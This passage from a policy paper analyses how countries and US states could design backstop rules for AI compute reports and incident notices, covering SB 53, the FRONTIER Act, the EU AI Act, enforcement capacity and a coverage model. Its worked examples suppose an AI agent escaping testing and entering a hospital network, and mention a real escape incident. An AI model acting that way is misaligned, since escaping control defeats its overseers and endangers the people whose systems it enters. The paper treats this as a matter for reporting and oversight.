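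B has to notify both A and developers. Under the tax model, systemic failure creates no duty for a subsidiary until the local authority notifies it. A developer may have no way of knowing that A has stopped forwarding its reports, and it would be unfair to fine it for missing a deadline it couldn't have known about.

A cure period gives A time to correct a gap before the backstop applies. The OECD encourages countries to set the local filing deadline no earlier than 12 months after the financial year ends. With an earlier deadline, a subsidiary might have to file locally because no agreement exists, even if the two governments then conclude one before the parent's report is due. A country may also wait 15 months, when copies from abroad normally arrive, although EU members must require local filing within 12. In an AI rule, B's deadline should also come after the date by which A should have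 shared the report, but the waiting period must still end before the training run begins.

### Ranking several backstop countries

If A fails, B and C both have a reason to demand the compute report, and D may too. Unless the rules rank B, C and D, the developer may have to file the report three times.

The minimum tax uses two methods. Among parent companies it follows the ownership chain, so an intermediate parent pays only if neither the ultimate parent nor a controlling intermediate parent above it has to apply a recognised rule. (Parents with substantial outside owners follow a different rule.) Among countries that apply the undertaxed profits rule it divides the tax by a formula:

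share = 50% × (employees in the country ÷ employees in all backstop countries) + 50% × (tangible assets in the country ÷ tangible assets in all backstop countries)

Suppose a group operates in two backstop countries, and one has 300 of the group's 400 employees and 20 percent of its tangible assets. That country collects 47.5 percent of the tax, which is half of its 75 percent share of employees plus half of its 20 percent share of assets.

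A formula can decide which country ranks first, even though a report, unlike a sum of money, can't usefully be divided among governments. For compute reports, the obvious measure is each country's share of the chips. In the split training run, B has 60 percent of the chips and C has 40 percent, so B would receive the report and send a copy to C. The ranking should use the shares planned as of the filing date, because otherwise the recipient could change during the run. D would rank last because it has no hardware.

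Letting the developer choose the authority, as a group chooses its surrogate parent, would be simpler and avoid disputes about percentages. But the developer would tend to choose whichever authority asks the fewest questions. Limiting the choice to countries that require equivalent reports and have agreements with all the others would reduce this problem.

Another of the minimum tax's rules is worth copying. If a country hasn't collected its allocated share from a group in an earlier year, its percentage for that group drops to zero until it does, and the other countries divide the tax between them. Under a similar rule for reports, B would lose first place if it received a report and failed to forward it to C, and would regain first place after sending the missing copy.

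The OECD's guidance advises against automatically exchanging locally filed reports, because several copies of one group's report could overwhelm and confuse officials. Within the EU, however, a directive requires such exchange. With a ranking, B would hold the only backstop copy, so forwarding it to C would add no conflicting versions. The filing in B would therefore resemble surrogate filing more than ordinary local filing.

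### Switching off the duty and avoiding double penalties

A backstop could end when the developer files in A, when A sends the copy, or when B receives it. This choice determines who bears the risk that A doesn't forward the report. If only receipt counts, a developer can file correctly in A and still owe a second report to B, but if filing in A is enough, B may not have the report when the run begins.

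For the minimum tax information return, governments bear the risk of a missing copy, because the group's duty to file locally ends once it has filed in a country with an exchange agreement in effect, whether or not the copy has arrived. This is the better general rule for AI compute reports, as long as B has a quick way to get a missing copy. Drawing on the Vietnamese rule, the developer would send B its receipt from A, keep a copy of the full report ready and provide it within three working days if B asks. This would be little extra work for the developer, since the report would already be written.

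Where the backstop applies, B should accept the report in the form A requires. The OECD encourages this flexibility in tax. If each country required its own form, most of the paperwork that the ranking removed would come back.

A declaration of systemic failure needs an end date so that it doesn't outlast the failure. B's declaration could lapse after twelve months unless B renews it with new evidence. It could lapse sooner if A supplies the missing reports and sends the next two on time. Reports already filed in B would remain valid after the lapse, but the developer would send corrections only to A, so that the two authorities didn't end up with different versions.

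The OECD's tax model leaves penalties to each country and assumes that governments will extend their existing ones. It has no protection against being fined twice for the same omission. An AI agreement could add some by subtracting what another country has already charged, as the minimum tax does. Suppose A has fined a developer €2 million for a missing report, and B may fine it up to €5 million for the same omission. B could collect at most €3 million.

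A flat ban on second penalties would be simpler, but A could abuse it by imposing a token fine to protect its own company. Subtracting A's fine from B's penalty removes that incentive. The subtraction should apply only to the same omission, because a false statement made to B is a separate offence. A developer that holds a valid receipt from A and hasn't been told of any failure should pay no penalty to B.

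### One training run in four situations

Suppose the split training run is due to start on 2 June. A's law requires a report thirty days earlier, on 3 May, and A's agreements give it seven days to share the report, until 10 May. B's backstop deadline is 17 May. B must forward any report it receives to C within a week, by 24 May. If B doesn't, the developer has until 31 May to file in C, which is still two days before training starts.

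| Situation | Developer files in A | Developer files in B | B has the report | C has the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collects and shares | 3 May | No | 10 May, from A | 10 May, from A |
| A collects but has no sharing agreement | 3 May | 17 May | 17 May, from the developer | 24 May, from B |
| A is in declared systemic failure | 3 May | 17 May | 17 May, from the developer | 24 May, from B |
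| A enforces but the developer defaults | 18 May, after an order from A | No | 19 May, from A | 19 May, from A |

When A collects and shares, the backstop never applies. The developer gives B and C its reference number and files nothing more.

If A has no agreement with B or C, that fact is public record, so the developer knows on 3 May that it will probably have to file again. It sends B the same document. If A and B conclude an agreement on 12 May and A sends the copy by 17 May, the developer owes B nothing. If A had no reporting law at all, the result would be nearly the same, except that the developer would file only in B.

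If A's failure to share reports is systemic, B has to activate its backstop in advance, based on A's past record. Suppose A has agreements with B and C but has sent neither of them any of the last four reports. B opens consultations on 1 February and gets no satisfactory answer within thirty days. On 8 March it publishes a declaration covering reports due from 1 April, and it notifies every developer that has booked a large amount of capacity in B. The developer still files in A on 3 May, because B can't release it from A's law. If B waited until 10 May to start, the run would be well under way before the declaration took effect.

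In the fourth situation, A's authority works but the developer ignores the deadline. By 10 May, B has received no copy of the report. B knows from the cluster owner that a customer has booked 30,000 chips from 2 June without giving a reference number, so it alerts A on 11 May. A orders the developer to file within a week. The developer files on 18 May, fifteen days late, and A fines it and forwards the report to B the next day.

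The backstop would have gained B very little here. Under the Tax Justice Network's approach, the missing copy alone would have created a duty to file in B by 17 May, two days before the copy from A arrived. A developer that had already ignored its own government might well have ignored B too. A and B would also have been pursuing the same company for the same document. An honest developer would have faced the same second demand if A had merely forwarded its copy late.

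The campaigners' approach has an advantage if A is slow or protects its companies, because B wouldn't have to prove anything about A. B can get much of this benefit with a time limit. If A hasn't obtained the report within two weeks of B's alert (by 25 May), B may demand that one report directly from the developer, without making a finding against A or affecting other developers there.

### A time limit for acknowledging incident notices

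None of these dates would suit an incident notice, because consultation alone takes a month. For incidents, the backstop could activate when the first authority fails to acknowledge the developer's notice within a set number of hours. The developer would then notify the next authority on a list. The health regulations provide a precedent for the 24-hour acknowledgement but not for notifying another authority, so this clause extends existing practice.

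The Medicare breach offers a rough test of the rule. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, staff found it 35.5 hours later, and the Australian Signals Directorate heard of the breach on 15 September. The test assumes that the rule had named the directorate as the next authority and that staff would have acknowledged the email as soon as they found it.

| Time limit | Expires | When the directorate learns of the breach |
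|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 10 September, 8.42 am | 10 September, five days earlier |
| 24 hours | 11 September, 2.42 am | 11 September, four days earlier |
| 48 hours | 12 September, 2.42 am | 15 September, no change |

The 48-hour limit fails because someone reads the email in time but no one acts on it for four days. An acknowledgement shows only that a notice has arrived. The health regulations address this by separately requiring an initial reply and the available information, each within 24 hours. An AI rule could similarly require the authority to acknowledge the notice within six hours and, within 24 hours, to name the official in charge and the first step taken. If the authority missed either deadline, the notice would go to the next authority.

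With a shorter limit, developers will more often notify a second authority that turns out not to be needed. Suppose an authority receives 50 notices a year and answers 90 percent of them within six hours and 98 percent within 24. The developer would then contact the next authority five times a year under the six-hour limit and once under the 24-hour limit. Sending five extra emails takes little effort, but each may describe an unfixed flaw. The developer could therefore leave the technical details out of the second notice and send them once an official at the next authority confirms receipt. Six hours seems reasonable while an agent is still active or a flaw is unfixed, and 24 hours for everything else.

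The next authority on the list should usually be in the same country. If D's health regulator doesn't answer about the hospital, D's cyber agency can contact the hospital and have the agent disconnected, whereas A can't. A comes next because it can order the developer to stop the agent and reach D's government through diplomatic channels. Under the divided filing described earlier, A already has a copy of the notice, so its task once the limit is missed is to find someone in D who will respond.

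The clause needs three provisions to work. First, an automatic reply must not stop the clock, because authorities would then install one to stop it. Second, the list of contacts must be current. The health regulations again provide a model, since they require each country to keep a contact point accessible at all times and confirm its details every year. Third, the developer must count as having met its own deadline once it has sent the notice to the listed address. If the authority doesn't respond, the developer should have to send only one more short message and should face no penalty.

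If the first authority answers late, the sequence ends. The first authority tells the next one that it has taken charge, and the developer answers questions from only one of them. If the two authorities can't settle who leads within 48 hours, the agreement could give the lead to the country where the affected system is located. Each missed deadline also leaves a dated record, which another country can later use as evidence of systemic failure by the authority that didn't respond.

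## Combining state, federal and European Union reporting duties

Within a single legal system, one legislature can rank the authorities, and this is where AI law comes closest to having a primary rule and a backstop. California law lets a federal rule replace the state's own incident reports. A bill in Congress would instead bar states from requiring such reports.

### California's equivalence clause

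The section of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces lets California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the incident reports, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. They don't have to require reports to California.

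A developer can rely on a designated federal rule only after declaring to OES that it intends to comply through that rule. California then treats the developer as complying with the state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The developer can withdraw the declaration and go back to reporting to OES.

A developer that breaks the designated federal rule also violates SB 53, so the clause can make a voluntary federal standard enforceable. Suppose federal guidance sets a five-day deadline for notice, with no penalty for missing it. A developer that has chosen to follow the guidance but gives notice on the tenth day violates California law, even though it would have met the state's own fifteen-day limit. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty.

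OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, for instance because a federal agency has extended the deadline to sixty days. The duty to report to OES then applies again. The section has no transitional rule, which could cause disputes. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 May and files its federal report on 3 May, and OES revokes the designation on 10 May, California's fifteen-day deadline is still 16 May. It is unclear whether the developer must also report the incident to OES. Drafters could remove the doubt by requiring OES to accept federal reports filed before the revocation.

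This is equivalence rather than a backstop, since the state duty applies until OES accepts a substitute. The clause includes a condition for switching off the state duty and a way to restore it. But whether OES must revoke the designation depends on what the federal rule requires, not on whether a federal agency collects the reports or acts on them. If the agency lost all its staff but the federal text stayed the same, the clause would not require OES to end the designation.

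California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so California's cities cannot require their own reports on that subject if OES fails.

A designation by OES would also have no effect outside California. A developer that followed the designated federal rule would still have to report in New York and Illinois unless their laws also accepted the federal filing. All three states define an incident the same way, so a federal trigger broad enough for California would probably be broad enough for the other two, but the three states' deadlines differ.

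### Federal reports under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It developed from a discussion draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Under that draft, developers would have reported incidents to both federal and state regulators (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The bill as introduced would have them report to the Commerce Department.

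Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Unlike in California, theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The federal duty could therefore cover an escape like the Hugging Face hack, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

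State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports, along with the summaries that large developers must send Commerce about risks from internal use. But the opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for three other sets of regulations but none for these. It also sets no deadline for Commerce to forward reports, so a state could wait a long time for its first one.

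The most urgent incidents may not reach Commerce. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill words this duty as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report the incident to Commerce. The attorneys general would then receive nothing through the opt-in either.

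A state attorney general who has opted in could also sue a developer for breaking these rules. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops. It resumes if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. This is a backstop with conditions for when it starts and stops, but it covers only enforcement. The state could enforce the duty to report to Commerce but could not demand a report for itself.

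### Where the ban on state duties exceeds the federal duty

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws it targets. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because the law is older than the bill. That argument would probably fail, because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' purpose is clear.

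Section 9's ban on state reporting duties would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, state reporting duties would end that day, and the federal channel might not open until 28 August. An incident on 1 June might therefore go unreported to either government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the same objection about safety audits, because the federal market for auditors would take years to establish. It also objects that the preemption never expires.

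The ban also covers more models than the federal duty. The duty applies only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but section 9 refers to incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Read literally, section 9 would stop a state from requiring reports on a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even though federal law would not require them. A court might read it more narrowly because the clause's heading mentions frontier AI.

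The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a lawsuit could open another gap. The bill does not tie the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the ban on state laws could remain in force. Congress could fix both this and the problem of the first 180 days by applying section 9(b) to incident reporting only while the federal duty is in force and its reporting channel is open.

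States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules for organisations that use AI. A state could still require a hospital to report an accident with an AI agent, because the hospital is the model's deployer, not its developer. The state would then learn about the harm, but it couldn't require the developer to provide a technical account.

### Floor preemption

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new section-by-section document that changes the ban to "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased.

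*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting. The only bill text available is still the July version, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the new version in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

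A federal floor might not preserve California's incident duty. SB 53 covers fewer incidents than the July bill and allows much more time to report them. Its one clear advantage is that OES receives the reports directly. The state could argue that this protects Californians in a way that a federal filing doesn't, but a developer could reply that a rule that covers fewer incidents and allows slower reports is weaker.

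Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This is hard to decide because a state rule can be stricter on one point and looser on another. For example, a state might require notice within 24 hours, but only of incidents that injure someone. If the test compares whole laws, nobody will know whether the state law remains in force until a court rules. If it compares each element, the state keeps its 24-hour deadline for injuries, and all other incidents go to Commerce under the federal rule.

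The element-by-element test is easier to apply, and Congress could list the elements: the trigger, deadline, recipient and penalty. The bill should also keep a disputed state rule in force until a court decides. Otherwise, developers could stop reporting based on their own legal opinion.

### One incident under three designs

Suppose that on 1 June a developer has good reason to believe an agent it was testing has escaped and entered a hospital's network in California. Nobody is hurt. Under each of three designs, the developer must report to Commerce by 4 June.

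In the first design, California imposes no reporting duty and relies on Commerce for a copy, which arrives after seven days. In the second, federal law sets a floor, and a stronger California law requires direct notice to the state within 24 hours. In the third, California has a backstop that requires the developer to file there by 14 June if the state has not received the federal copy, or by the federal deadline if Commerce has no working channel. The 24-hour law and the backstop are hypothetical.

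| What happens at Commerce | Federal rule only | Federal floor and stronger state rule | Federal rule and state backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives the report and shares it | California learns on 11 June; 1 filing | 2 June; 2 filings | 11 June; 1 filing |
| It receives the report but doesn't share it | California isn't told; 1 filing | 2 June; 2 filings | 14 June; 2 filings |
| It has no working channel | California isn't told; no filing | 2 June; 1 filing | 4 June; 1 filing |

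The stronger state rule requires the fastest reporting in every row, but the middle column applies only if California has passed such a rule. Under the current SB 53, that column would match the federal-only column, because an escape that injures nobody doesn't trigger the state's reporting duty.

The extra filing adds little work when one state requires it. If the agent had entered systems in ten states with ten such laws, the developer would have to make eleven filings within three days. The backstop would require only one if Commerce shared the report with all ten states. Its weakness is the delay in the second row, where California waits almost two weeks to learn about an intruder in one of its hospitals.

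A federal law could set separate rules for the short notice and the full report, as two countries can. It could set a floor that lets states require the notice within 24 hours when an incident affects a system on their territory, and a backstop that lets them demand the full report only if Commerce fails to share it.

### One rulebook or fifty

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors call it a "national, risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states could define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules could cost small businesses so much that some would leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on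 AI Regulation*). He wants a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it doesn't measure the cost of incident reporting.

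The argument about small businesses is weak for incident reports, because few small companies train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The argument about conflicting definitions is also weaker than usual, since California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus among state bills on frontier AI. Industry's better argument is that nothing requires the next ten states to copy the first three.

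States mainly argue that they acted because Congress didn't. Governor Newsom made this point in his SB 53 signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required incidents to be reported to a state AI office within fifteen days. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and no federal duty replaced it.

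States also want to respond when the technology changes. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the discussion draft. At the December panel, Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes that limit to the FRONTIER Act, but the July bill has no end date, which makes Fiefia's objection stronger. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and most of the incidents in the FRONTIER Act are of that kind. His position therefore supports a federal primary rule better than fifty equal state rules.

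Some critics of preemption also want a federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so much state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. States would have little reason to require a second full report if a strong federal law already required one and they could count on receiving it.

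SB 53 already makes a single filing possible. The incident duty in the July bill looks strict enough for OES to designate, and a developer could then satisfy both governments by filing once with Commerce. Preemption would also allow a single filing, but California could no longer restore its own duty if Congress later weakened the federal one. The strongest argument for section 9(b) is that California's clause is optional and other states might not adopt one.

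### National authorities and the European AI Office

In the European Union, incident reporting duties depend on the product and the company that made it. Suppose D is a member state, and one company made the hospital's agent while another made the underlying model. If the agent is a high-risk system, Article 73 of the AI Act requires its maker to report to the national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred. That authority must notify the European Commission. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities "as appropriate".

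The two reports come from different companies and contain different facts. The agent's maker knows which permissions the agent had at the hospital, and the model's developer knows whether the same failure has occurred elsewhere. The duties are parallel, and each authority depends partly on the other for facts missing from the report it receives.

Separate recipients are harder to justify when one company makes both the model and the system. Article 75 gives the AI Office supervisory powers in that situation. Article 75(1a), added in 2026, sends some developers' incident reports straight to the AI Office. The recipient depends on the kind of developer, not on whether another authority has failed, so the change doesn't make either authority a backstop.

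Another paragraph of Article 75 is closer to a backstop. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model, despite all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. But the paragraph applies only once an investigation is under way, so it doesn't help if nobody has reported the incident.

The EU also has a remedy for systemic failure that countries A and D lack. The Commission could take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for persistently ignoring Article 73. This pressures the government at fault and spares developers a second filing, but such cases often take years. For individual incidents, the EU could let the AI Office demand a report directly from the agent's maker if the national authority hasn't forwarded one within a fixed number of days of the AI Office's request. The maker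 would no longer have to report once the national authority's copy arrived. The AI Office would often know about the accident, because the model's developer might already have reported it under Article 55.

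## Checking whether a country can enforce its own reporting rule

Primary authorities can fail to enforce a reporting rule for different reasons, and a second filing under a backstop rule doesn't fix all of them. For example, if country A's officials lack the skill to check a compute report, sending the same report to country B helps only if B's officials can check it.

### Four things a country may lack

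To enforce a reporting rule, a country needs a legal duty on developers to report, the power to compel a report, staff who can check it, and a source of information other than the developer. If there is no duty, a developer can legally stay silent. If officials lack the power to compel a report, they can only ask for one. They also need skilled staff to catch a false total in a report, and independent information to find out that a developer filed nothing.

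B can test for each of these from outside.

| What A may lack | Test that B can apply | What B shouldn't accept as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Is a rule in force that names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty? | A bill, a strategy or a voluntary code |
| Power to compel | Can the authority order a company to produce a report, and has it ever obtained one that way? | A general mandate to oversee AI |
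| Skilled staff | How many technical staff check reports, how many cases does each handle, and can they find an error in a specimen report? | The authority's total headcount |
| Independent information | Has the authority ever opened an inquiry into a missing report because of evidence from someone other than the developer? | A register of reports received |

For the specimen report, B could describe the split training run but give its total as 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of about 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An official who knows how to estimate training compute from the hardware will catch the error in a few minutes. A harder specimen could omit one site but include a power contract that reveals it.

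Legal powers are the easiest of the four to look up, so assessors tend to give them too much weight. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws, concludes that formal powers do not by themselves show enforcement capacity. It proposes recording staffing, funding, caseloads and published outcomes, none of which its own dataset yet covers in a structured way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores resources, but it gives the highest mark to a policy that guarantees long-term funding and requires specific expertise, so a government could earn that mark before hiring any staff.

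Published outcomes can also mislead. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* warns that visible enforcement may be concentrated in countries with better administration and reporting. If A's website lists no enforcement actions, B should ask A for its unpublished figures before concluding that A is inactive.

The European AI Office meets some of these tests better than others. European law imposes the duty, and Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the office its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The trade site Forkast reports that on 29 August 2026, four weeks after these powers took effect, the office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If that account is right, the office has at least begun to use its power to compel developers to provide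 information.

The AI Office's staffing is harder to judge. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the whole office at more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The figures probably differ because they cover different units and dates. The new posts would bring the two units to about 111 people, still below the minimum of 160 that a Pour Demain report, cited by Lawfare, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

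Some EU member states don't have an authority to test. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), 16 of the 27 had not properly designated a national supervisor in November 2026, over a year after the deadline. Ten had made only a provisional choice, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had made none. In March of that year, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, a tracker run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute showed that nine states had named both of the authorities the AI Act requires.

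If D were one of the six, European law would bind the maker of the hospital's agent, but D would have no office to receive the maker's report. The practical damage is limited for now because the rules for most high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

### Evaluation bodies and older regulators

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created only 31 of them for AI. Another 84 already existed and later received a formal AI mandate, and the remaining 29 deal with AI as part of their existing work, without a formal mandate for it. Ministries and sector regulators make up more than half of the 144.

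About 48 percent of all the bodies have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI do. These are the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

The gap is widest among bodies that evaluate models. Eleven jurisdictions have such a body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If its staff suspected from a model's performance that the developer had used far more computing power than it reported, they could tell a ministry or publish their findings, but they couldn't order the developer to correct the report.

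Older regulators can compel companies, but often only the ones they already supervise. D's health regulator could demand the hospital's records but probably not the developer's logs. The Netherlands' draft law gives AI supervision to eight existing authorities instead of creating a new one, according to Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act*. These authorities know their own sectors, and the draft requires them to agree on how to share information. But B would need to know which of the eight holds a given report, so the planned central contact point matters more than it would in a country with one AI authority.

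Schwab and colleagues conclude that evaluation bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. Their data support only the point about authority, because the study recorded legal powers and not staff, budgets or technical skill. An institute that gained the power to demand reports might still lack the staff to read them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that few fields have fiercer competition for staff than AI, and that the experts who led drafting of the European Code of Practice doubted the EU had enough resources to enforce it.

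An authority can also be stronger than its formal powers suggest. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues AI guidance that isn't legally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. A Japanese expert said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If A's supervisor gets every report it asks for through such guidance, B has no reason to activate a backstop, even though A fails a test based only on statutes.

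### A simple model of coverage

An illustrative model shows how much a backstop can add. Let p be the chance that the primary authority obtains a report that is due. Let d be the chance that the backstop authority learns that a report is missing, and q the chance that it then obtains it. Coverage, the share of due reports that at least one of the two authorities obtains, is

C = p + (1 − p) × d × q

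The values below are invented.

| Situation | p | d | q | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| A is weak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| A is weak and B detects more | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Suppose 100 reports are due and A, being weak, obtains 30 of them. If B learns of 35 of the 70 missing reports and obtains 28, then 42 reach neither authority. If B learns of 63 instead, it obtains about 50, and about 20 reach neither. The same improvement in detection adds little when A is strong, raising the total obtained by either authority from 94 to about 97. B should therefore focus its detection effort where it has reason to think A is weak.

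The value of q depends largely on what B can do to a developer that refuses. The model counts every report equally, although a developer with something to hide is less likely to file. It also counts a report that arrives after the training run as a success. Most importantly, it treats p, d and q as independent, which they often won't be.

### Reliance and shared records

A backstop may lead the primary country to do less. Suppose A obtains 60 percent of due reports by itself (p = 0.6). Adding B as a backstop with d = 0.5 and q = 0.8 raises coverage to 76 percent. If A then cuts its effort because of the backstop and p falls to 0.3, coverage drops to 58 percent, slightly less than A achieved alone.

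With these values, A can let p fall to one third before coverage drops below 0.60. If B's detection rate is 0.9, coverage stays at 0.72 even if A stops collecting. Relying on the backstop therefore does the most harm when the backstop is weak.

Nobody has observed this effect in AI reporting, because no country has such a backstop. A government with few technical officials would have a reason to assign them to other work. But if it let its own collection lapse, it would lose its early view of its developers' plans, and those developers would have to deal with a foreign authority, which they might complain about. The temptation to do so is probably strongest in a country that collected reports mainly for others' benefit. B could reduce that temptation by making any technical or financial help conditional on A continuing to collect reports.

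B will detect fewer missing reports if it depends on A's records. Suppose A obtains 60 of 100 due reports. Its register lists ten of the other 40 as overdue but omits the remaining 30, because A never learned of those training runs. If the register is B's only source, B can learn of at most ten missing reports. Then d is at most 0.25 and coverage is at most 0.68, below the 0.76 that B might have expected.

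If A cuts its effort, its register will get worse too. If p is 0.3 and only seven of the 70 missing reports are marked as overdue, d falls to 0.1 and coverage falls to about 0.36.

An independent source breaks this link. In the case where A obtains 60 reports, B might also have evidence that reveals half of all missing reports, whether or not they appear in A's register. The chance that both sources miss a report is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, so d rises to 0.625 and coverage to 0.80.

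### Evidence from outside the weak country

Several kinds of evidence could reveal a missing report without A's help.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and export officials | Who bought many chips and where they went | Resale, smuggling and remote rental |
| Compute-provider records | Cluster owners in B and C | Large customers and how long they rented chips | Developers' own clusters and customers hidden behind resellers |
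| Power use | Utilities and grid operators | That a large site is running | What the chips are doing and for whom |
| Whistleblowers | The developer's staff | That a particular report was due and nobody filed it | Whatever staff are afraid to disclose |
| Incident monitors | Researchers and international bodies | Public incidents missing from official reports | Accidents and intrusions that nobody made public |

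Export controls show what records of chip sales might contain. The ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed a US rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind. The rule called for exporters to notify US officials even of shipments below the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips. Data-centre operators with a special authorisation had to account for all their chips twice a year and accept inspections. Under a similar rule, the exporting country would have a record of the 30,000 chips in B whatever A did. But if A were the United States, its own government would hold the export records, and B would again depend on the country it was checking.

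These records also contain little about who uses the chips. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, said on the podcast that a company can use chips remotely from another country, which the rule didn't address. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said that the US export agency had limited capacity to check, and that without a baseline of where the chips were, the task was like finding a needle in a haystack.

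Power use is harder to conceal. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the 50,000 chips in the split training run need 70 megawatts, 42 of them in B. B's utility would know about a load of that size. B would then have to ask the cluster's owner which customer was using it.

A whistleblower can provide evidence that the developer knew a report was due, which the physical evidence lacks. The European Commission has introduced a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But if an employer in A identifies the whistleblower, B's promise of confidentiality can't stop it from dismissing or suing them. The whistleblower needs protection under A's law. SB 53 provides this in California, but many countries may not.

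Public monitors offer a partial check on incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The increase may reflect more attention as well as more accidents.

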